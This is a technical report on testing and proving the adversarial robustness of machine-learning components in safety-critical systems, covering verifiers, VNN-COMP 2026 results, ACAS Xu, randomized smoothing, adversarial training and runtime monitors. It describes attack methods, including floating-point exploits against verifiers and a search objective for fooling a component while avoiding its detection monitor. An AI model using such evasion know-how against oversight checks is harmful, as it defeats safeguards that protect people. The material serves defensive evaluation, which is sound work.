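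Real attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. They also describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with methods such as cropping and blurring instead of gradient searches. The sample excluded pages that had fooled the detector into a confident answer, so the study can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. But its findings are a good reason to test crude alterations as well as PGD.

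### What an assessor needs to see

A test report has to give the assessor the full threat model, not just a statement such as "the detector withstood PGD". The threat model includes the perturbation set with its distance measure and ε, or the size and position of a printed pattern. The report also has to give the number of inputs tested, because this affects the sampling error. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6 per cent for one network on 1,000 photographs, with a margin of error from sampling alone of about 2.8 percentage points either way.

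The report should then list the attacks, losses, step sizes, number of steps, restarts and queries used in the search. A large number of steps is weak evidence of a thorough search, because Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD usually stops improving after a few iterations, often far from the worst input. A graph of robust accuracy against the search budget is more informative. If the curve is still falling at the end, the tester stopped too early. A flat curve is reassuring only if accuracy levels off at about the same value under different kinds of attack.

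Testers should combine the results of several attacks input by input, as AutoAttack does. If one attack defeats 30 images out of 100 and another defeats a different 30, the robust accuracy is at most 40 per cent, although either attack alone would give an estimate of 70 per cent.

Testers should report adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, separately from other tests, and include the ones that failed. For each attack, they should state which part of the defence it targeted, who carried it out and whether they had the model's final weights. If the developers change the defence afterwards, someone has to design new attacks against the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final evaluation on test data, which suggests that a team that keeps adjusting its model until a particular attack fails can no longer use that failure as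 evidence of robustness.

Finally, the report should separate the results by the classes and errors that matter for the hazard. In a test with 1,000 objects, of which 50 are pedestrians, attacks might succeed against 40 of the pedestrians and 60 of the other objects. Overall robust accuracy would then be 90 per cent, but for pedestrians it would be 20 per cent. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake, but one that fails to detect the pedestrian won't. An untargeted search may stop at the harmless mistake, so the tester should also run a targeted search for the dangerous one.

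## When can robustness be proved?

A search can miss failures, so ruling them out requires a proof that covers every input in the perturbation set. Software can produce such a proof if the network or the set is small enough.

This software, called a verifier, takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have, and checks whether any input in the set breaks the property. It can report that the property holds, report a violation with an input that causes it, or stop without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

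A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier can show that a property holds, but if it stops without an answer, the assessor still doesn't know whether the component is robust.

### Intervals on a network with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both are originally 1, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network calculates:

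> h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
>
> h₂ = x₁ + x₂
>
> output = h₂ − h₁

The output must stay above 1.7. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image networks contain thousands of ReLUs.

*Interval propagation* calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
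| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Output | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 2.2 − 0 = 2.2 |

The true minimum is 1.8, but this method gives a lower bound of 1.6, so it can't show that the output stays above 1.7. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₂, which occurs only when both inputs are 0.9, with the highest h₁, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.1, and x₁ can't have both values at once. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

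Splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives a proof:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 1.8.

Every permitted input belongs to at least one of these cases, so the output is always above 1.7. The second case needs the algebra as well as the split, because separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ would still give 1.6.

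### Solvers that split only when they must

Each ReLU can double the number of cases a proof has to cover, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest examples.

Typical examples can be much easier. Katz and colleagues' solver extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that break the ReLU's rule. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. The solver also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, which often shows that a ReLU's input can have only one sign. After it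 had split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, these limits often determined which case applied to each of the others.

With a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

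The most successful verifiers now replace intervals with straight-line bounds. In our network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range h₁ is never above the line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line for h₁ gives:

> output ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.9, where it equals 1.7. This bound is better than 1.6 because it still depends on the original inputs, but it proves only that the output is at least 1.7, not that it is *above* 1.7.

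*Branch-and-bound* combines such bounds with splitting. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole input set. If that doesn't settle the question, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into two branches, one for each sign, and bounds each branch. It drops the settled branches and splits the others again, though our network needs only one split.

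The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to get the tightest bound for the network as a whole. The β refers to multipliers that bring the condition behind each branch, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, into the calculation. The method is fast because graphics processors can handle many branches at once.

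### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

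α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025 according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 cases, or 94 per cent, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were violations. A deliberately simple tool that ran an attack and then calculated linear bounds without any branching solved 46 per cent.

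The results varied widely between groups of cases:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
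| Classifiers for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its robustness is to prove. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their questions allowed every pixel value to change, though only by one grey level. The transformers labelled only 60 to 62 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

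No tool proved robustness for the traffic-sign readers, and all 36 solved cases were violations. The competition also included a simplified object detector, for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 66 of 72 cases. The detector's images were 52 by 52 pixels, far fewer pixels than a car's camera records.

The 94 per cent depends heavily on how the organisers and teams chose the cases. Almost a third were easy questions about the sentence filters, and without them the share drops to 91 per cent. But the designers also made some groups of questions harder by removing photographs that a simple method could verify. A more representative figure comes from 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent unanswered.

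### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers together with violations reported without a valid counterexample, and eight of the 13 tools had at least one result of either kind. A new tool called Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that damaged its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems that its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers. The team hid counterexamples in these problems where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them.

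These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network once on the counterexample, but the organisers could usually catch a false proof only if another tool found a violation. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it solved only 49 of the 200 cases with photographs in 100 classes. Nobody showed that any of ACT's transformer proofs was false, but a false proof would have been hard to expose because the designers had removed transformer cases in which a strong attack succeeded. An assessor should treat such a result with caution until a second verifier confirms it.

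The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases with no recorded wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. When new verifiers can appear this quickly, relying on a tool's reputation isn't enough. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require a proof that separate software can check.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

The most thoroughly studied example of verification is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and the networks together took up less than 3 megabytes.

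The system uses seven pieces of information: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of 45 networks the system uses, one for each combination of nine time values and five kinds of advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs and calculates a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

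Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that simulation can't rule out faults between the tested points. They checked ten properties, each covering a whole region of possible encounters:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
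| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| With the intruder close and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
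| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Three other rules about consistent advice | 1 for each | Proved |

Katz and colleagues decided the 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. This may be reasonable, but it also means the team had written a property it didn't need. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

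The 41 proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

### Good advice can still lead to a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the aircraft turns, the positions change and the system gives new advice a second later. A network could meet every property and still lead the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. Engineers therefore need a *closed-loop* analysis, which includes the movement of the aircraft. This addresses what ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls reachability.

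Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis by working backwards from collisions. They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, into small regions.
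2. For each region, calculate every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep the states in which the advice would have led to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If no path led back to that distance, the rounded system was safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran used finer rounding and tried again. They eventually found encounters in which the original networks also allowed a collision without rounding.

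Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can't be considered safe under harder ones. However, when Bak and Tran restricted the operational design domain by setting tighter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, they could prove the rounded version safe. These results apply to the early prototype and are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

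### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN must analyse a network's internal calculations, which limits the size and type of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by running the network many times on noisy copies of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a change the method can tolerate.

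The developer takes an ordinary classifier and builds a new one around it. For each picture, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the original network on each copy and outputs the most common label. If the original network gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the new classifier's answer:

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

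R is the certified radius, measured as a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the function Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The formula is the same because the worst case for a smoothed classifier is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Shifting the picture by a length L then reduces the share of votes for the original label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 99 to about 91 per cent, a shift of 1 to 63 per cent, and a shift of 1.16 to 50 per cent, where the outcome of the vote could change. A curved boundary can't make the share fall faster than this, so the formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier rather than the estimate it gives for an ordinary network.

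That guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If all 299 copies in a sample receive the same label, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99. But if a tester certifies 1,000 pictures this way, as many as 50 of the certificates could be based on an overestimate of p. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the tester needs 688 copies, all with the same label.

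The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the largest radius that the tester can certify at σ = 0.5 with 99.9 per cent confidence is about 1.9. Ten million copies raise it only to about 2.4.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. If a carmaker certifies the smoothed version but runs the original network once per frame to save time, the certificate doesn't apply to the car. At ten frames per second, voting over 1,000 copies of each frame would take 10,000 network runs per second. The certificate covers only whether the label changes, so the vote can still be wrong.

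A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of our 224 by 224 picture can alter each by only three quarters of a grey level. The noise in the vote has a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels. The original network therefore has to recognise objects through that noise to protect against changes that nobody would see.

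### Rounding errors and different chips

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order of operations changes the answer, and different chips and software libraries may add the same numbers in a different order.

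These floating-point errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs where they matter. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient way to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. It also shows how to construct a network that makes an incomplete verifier give wrong results, which matters to a buyer who gets both a network and its proof from the same supplier.

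Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that their measures against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The problem has also affected VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits within a small tolerance, so judges could in principle count both one tool's proof of a property and another's report of a violation as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the limits exactly. If its output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise tools that had reported a proof.

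Verifiers can reduce the risk by always rounding their bounds in the safe direction. PyRAT, which came third, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. A team can also add a margin to the requirement. If the output must stay above 1.7 and the team knows that rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the team can prove that the exact output stays above 1.701.

Changes made for deployment can be much larger than rounding errors. To fit a network onto a small chip in a car, engineers often store its weights as 8-bit integers, which creates a slightly different network. The proof for the original doesn't apply to it, so they have to verify the version that the car will run, along with any resizing or compression of the image before it reaches the network. NNV, one of the competing tools, can check whether a property holds when the weights change slightly, which could cover some of these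 differences.

### One picture at a time

Most proofs for image networks cover small changes around particular test pictures. If a team certifies 950 out of 1,000 pictures, the claim that the detector is robust for about 95 per cent of pictures on the road is still a statistical estimate, even if all 950 proofs are correct. The estimate has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way and depends on the test pictures being representative.

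Robustness can also vary widely between inputs, so a proof around one input may not hold around another. Katz and colleagues tested one collision-avoidance network around five arbitrary points. At three points, the network's advice stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.025 could not.

The ten ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because they cover whole regions of encounters. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that a small change to any input never alters a network's scores much. This requires the solver to analyse two copies of the network together, and they succeeded only on small networks.

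### Fog as a single variable

A proof for changes of one grey level doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens. But a verifier doesn't have to work with a limit on each pixel. A *semantic* perturbation set describes a meaningful change with a few variables. A simple formula for fog mixes each pixel x with a uniform grey g:

> x′ = (1 − t)x + tg

The variable t is the density of the fog. With t = 0.5 and g = 200, a dark pixel of 40 becomes 120, a change of 80 grey levels. The developers can add this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier's input is one variable, t, instead of 150,528 separate pixel values. The verifier can then cover large changes because it doesn't have to check pictures that the formula can't produce.

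That is also the method's weakness. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a formula with the same t for every pixel is wrong for a road scene. A better formula would have to include the distance to each object.

*Generative* perturbation sets replace the formula with a second network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. The verifier treats the generator and the component as one network and checks a range of the generator's inputs. VNN-COMP 2026 included several examples. In one, a generator slanted handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 violations. In another, a generator produced camera pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, with four other variables controlling the surroundings, and the component estimated the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stayed within its limits in 8 of 21 cases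 and found violations in 12.

Some sets described in physical terms are still tiny. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 cases about the movement of an indoor robot's camera, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The cases represent each movement as separate limits for every pixel, which also allow many pictures that no movement of the camera could produce.

Generative sets address the objection that proofs concern only meaningless pixel changes, but the proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. Somebody has to show that these include the pictures the camera will record. A team could collect 1,000 real pictures in fog and check how many the generator can closely reproduce. If it fails on 50, the proof probably doesn't cover about 5 per cent of foggy pictures, and these may well be the ones with the thickest fog.

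## How robust can models be made, and at what cost?

The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network misclassifies all of them under the same attack. Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, which takes far more computation than ordinary training and often lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

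### Training on the attacker's pictures

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average of the *worst* loss an attacker could cause:

> minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of J(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network f, x for a training picture, y for its correct label and S for the perturbation set, from which the attacker picks the change δ. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training, so researchers call this a min-max problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this loop:

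1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and give each a small random change.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on each picture, moving its values by two grey levels per step and never more than eight in total.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the clean pictures and to bring the outputs for the altered pictures closer to those for the clean ones.
4. Repeat with the next batch, running the attack again because the network has changed.

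Each round costs about nine times as much as a round of ordinary training.

Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with a multi-step one, but it can collapse, meaning that the network learns to resist that particular attack and loses its resistance to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with the one-step method FGSM, using perturbations of 12 grey levels, labelled 80.2 per cent of clean pictures correctly and none under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong one-step method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.5 per cent. Only a multi-step method did better in the paper's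 comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

Data augmentation also alters the training pictures, but at random instead of by search, so it adds little computation. One method, AugMix, blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. According to *RobustBench*, it raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 network on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C from 39.5 to 49.3 per cent, and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures. Augmentation is the sensible first step against fog and sensor noise, but it is a poor defence against an attacker.

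Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a proof method. The developer uses interval or linear bounds to calculate an upper limit on the loss over the whole perturbation set, and trains the network to lower that limit. This also makes the finished network easier to verify. The one CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust dates from 2020. Its proven accuracy is 32.2 per cent and its accuracy under attack is 32.6 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it labels only 44.7 per cent of clean pictures correctly. Later methods may do better.

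### The current records

The leading entries on RobustBench are:

| Pictures | Largest permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 grey levels per value | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length of 0.5, with values from 0 to 1 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 grey levels per value | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 grey levels per value | 78.6% | 59.7% |

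In April 2026 the top-scoring network on CIFAR-10, when each pixel may change by up to eight grey levels, was still the one Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The network from the 2018 paper that established PGD training scores 44.0 per cent on the same test.

The leaderboard doesn't include every result. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 75.0 per cent robust and 95.8 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They tested with AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack might lower the robust figure. For example, a network called MeanSparse scored 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.1 per cent under an attack adapted to its extra component.

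These figures depend heavily on the size of the permitted change. For the main method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.1 per cent at two grey levels to 42.4 at eight and 32.1 at twelve. Clean accuracy fell from 89.0 to 71.1 per cent because each successive network was trained against larger changes. On CIFAR-100, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy for multi-step training of 23.8 per cent at eight grey levels and 4.1 per cent at 32.

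### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the losses:

> loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. The fitted value of E implies a maximum robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. The researchers' record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth of that.

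To find out where the ceiling came from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. On average, they named the original class in about 64 per cent of them. Assuming people would have classified all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent and human accuracy to 96.5 per cent.

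Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than their eyesight, so 90.5 per cent isn't a measure of human robustness. The match with the formula could also be a coincidence. The invalid pictures are a more solid finding because anyone can look at them. They show that changing each value by only eight grey levels can change the right answer for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

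Bad test pictures explain only part of the gap, though. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90 per cent confident that it saw, say, a cat. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while by the same measure real photographs of a class vary in about ten. The network's "cat" region therefore fills nearly all of the image space, and any other picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the best networks' regions varied in far more than ten directions. This is a correlation, so shrinking the regions might not be enough to make a network robust.

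The best networks fail on at least 25 pictures in 100 at this perturbation size, so they cannot meet a worst-case requirement of 99 per cent, which would allow only one failure. The benchmark counts every confusion of a cat with a dog, and a component with a narrower task may do better, as the small collision-avoidance networks did. A team that needs a figure near 100 per cent can restrict the perturbation set to changes it can justify, such as a range of fog densities, or narrow the operating domain. If it can do neither, the rest of the system has to handle the failures.

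### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be built into the task. Suppose one feature of a picture gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and is hard to alter. Hundreds of other features are each only slightly better than chance, but combined they are right 99 per cent of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will use these weak features. An attacker can shift each of them slightly and reverse their combined result, so a robust model has to ignore them and accept 95 per cent accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

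Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image sets don't look like this. In the common benchmarks, pictures from different classes differ by much more than the permitted changes, so a network could in principle be both accurate and robust. They blamed the training methods for the loss of accuracy. The invalid pictures weaken this reply somewhat, because the distance between two existing photographs doesn't show how people would label the pictures in between.

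Newer results support Yang's view that much of the accuracy lost in making models robust is avoidable. Wu and colleagues trained one type of network on the real CIFAR-10 photographs alone and got 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent robust accuracy under PGD. When nine tenths of the training pictures came from a set of 50 million generated ones, the figures were 94.4 and 73.8 per cent. The extra data raised both by about 17 points, which could not have happened if the two kinds of accuracy were simply in conflict. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans can't count on the same gain, because somebody would have to show that generated scans depict disease correctly.

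In practice, adversarial training still often lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.5 per cent, while an adversarially trained one has 64.0 per cent, and 35.0 per cent under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes this loss as a common trade-off. Developers can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with a weight in the loss function, but a higher weight doesn't always increase robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 93.1 per cent and robust accuracy from 71.3 to 70.7 per cent.

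Combining two networks can give a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 83.1 per cent, about eight points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. However, it has to run both networks on every image. The National Academies recommend research on mixing models or switching between them, because a single robust model may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

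### Robust to one change, worse under another

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve results on average but worsen them in fog. In one example from *RobustBench*, an ordinary network labelled 74.4 per cent of pictures correctly in the most severe artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent right. A team that retrains a component to fix one weakness therefore has to repeat the tests for all the other disturbances in the requirement.

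### What the rest of the system can take over

A runtime monitor is a separate check that flags inputs or outputs for which the component should not be trusted. The National Academies expect a vision system to need a novelty detector, which flags objects unlike those in the training data, and a second detector to check whether the system is still inside its operational design domain. The car from the earlier examples might combine a rain sensor, a light meter and a check for a dirty lens.

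Suppose a detector fails on one in 1,000 disturbed inputs, or 1,000 in a million. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures, 100 get through, or one in 10,000 inputs. But if its developers measured the 90 per cent on frames with thick fog or a covered lens, the monitor may catch a smaller share of the detector's failures. For example, 400 of the failures might happen on such frames, where the monitor catches 360. The other 600 might happen on frames that look normal, where it catches only 60. Then 580 failures get through, or about one in 1,700 inputs.

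Testing a monitor also takes real failures, which are rarer in more reliable components. Under the sampling rule used earlier, a monitor must catch 29 failures out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of them. A component that fails once in 1,000 inputs produces 29 failures in about 29,000 trials, but one that fails once in a million needs about 29 million.

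False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it flags 1 per cent of the inputs that the detector handles correctly, it raises 9,990 false alarms alongside its 900 useful ones. At ten frames per second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds. The team could require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in the extra 0.2 seconds.

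### When the monitor fails with the component

Novelty detectors often use features that the component has learned, so they are weakest where the component is weakest. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A novelty detector built on its features would probably accept any large animal in the snow as a familiar bear. More generally, a network learns only the features its training task requires, and these may not capture what makes a new object unusual. Developers can test the detector on unusual objects they have thought of, but they can't check before deployment whether these represent the ones it will encounter.

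Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 if their failures are independent. But suppose half of the camera's misses involve people stepping out from behind a parked van, and the radar misses half of those people as well. Both sensors then miss about one pedestrian in 3,900. Models trained on the same recordings, or on data labelled by the same people, can also miss the same cases even when their sensors differ. A team therefore has to measure how often the parts fail together, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent.

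### Simple fallbacks

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safe in response. A car can slow down, a landing aid can hand over to the pilot, scan-reading software can send the image to a doctor unscored, and a bank can hold a payment for review. A milder response is often better than stopping. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, which gives the camera a better view.

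The fallback should be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. One option is a fixed rule that brakes whenever the radar reports an object within stopping distance, whatever label the camera gives it. This rule doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar picture, but it still depends on the radar. Fallbacks can also fail. If the fallback in our example works 95 times out of 100, it mishandles 45 of the 900 caught failures, and the total that gets through rises from 100 to 145.

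None of these rates holds against someone who knows about the monitor. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. An attacker who can calculate the monitor's alarm score can include it in the search:

> maximise J(x′) − λ × alarm(x′)

J is the component's loss, and the weight λ sets how strongly the search favours inputs that don't trigger the monitor. A test of the monitor therefore has to attack the component and the monitor together, with full knowledge of both. The tester should also try to trigger false alarms, because an attacker who can't make a car miss a pedestrian may instead set off its monitor and leave it stopped in a motorway lane.

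## What do general AI laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks, but specifies no test or pass mark for either. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the European standards that should supply the details were still unfinished in autumn 2026.

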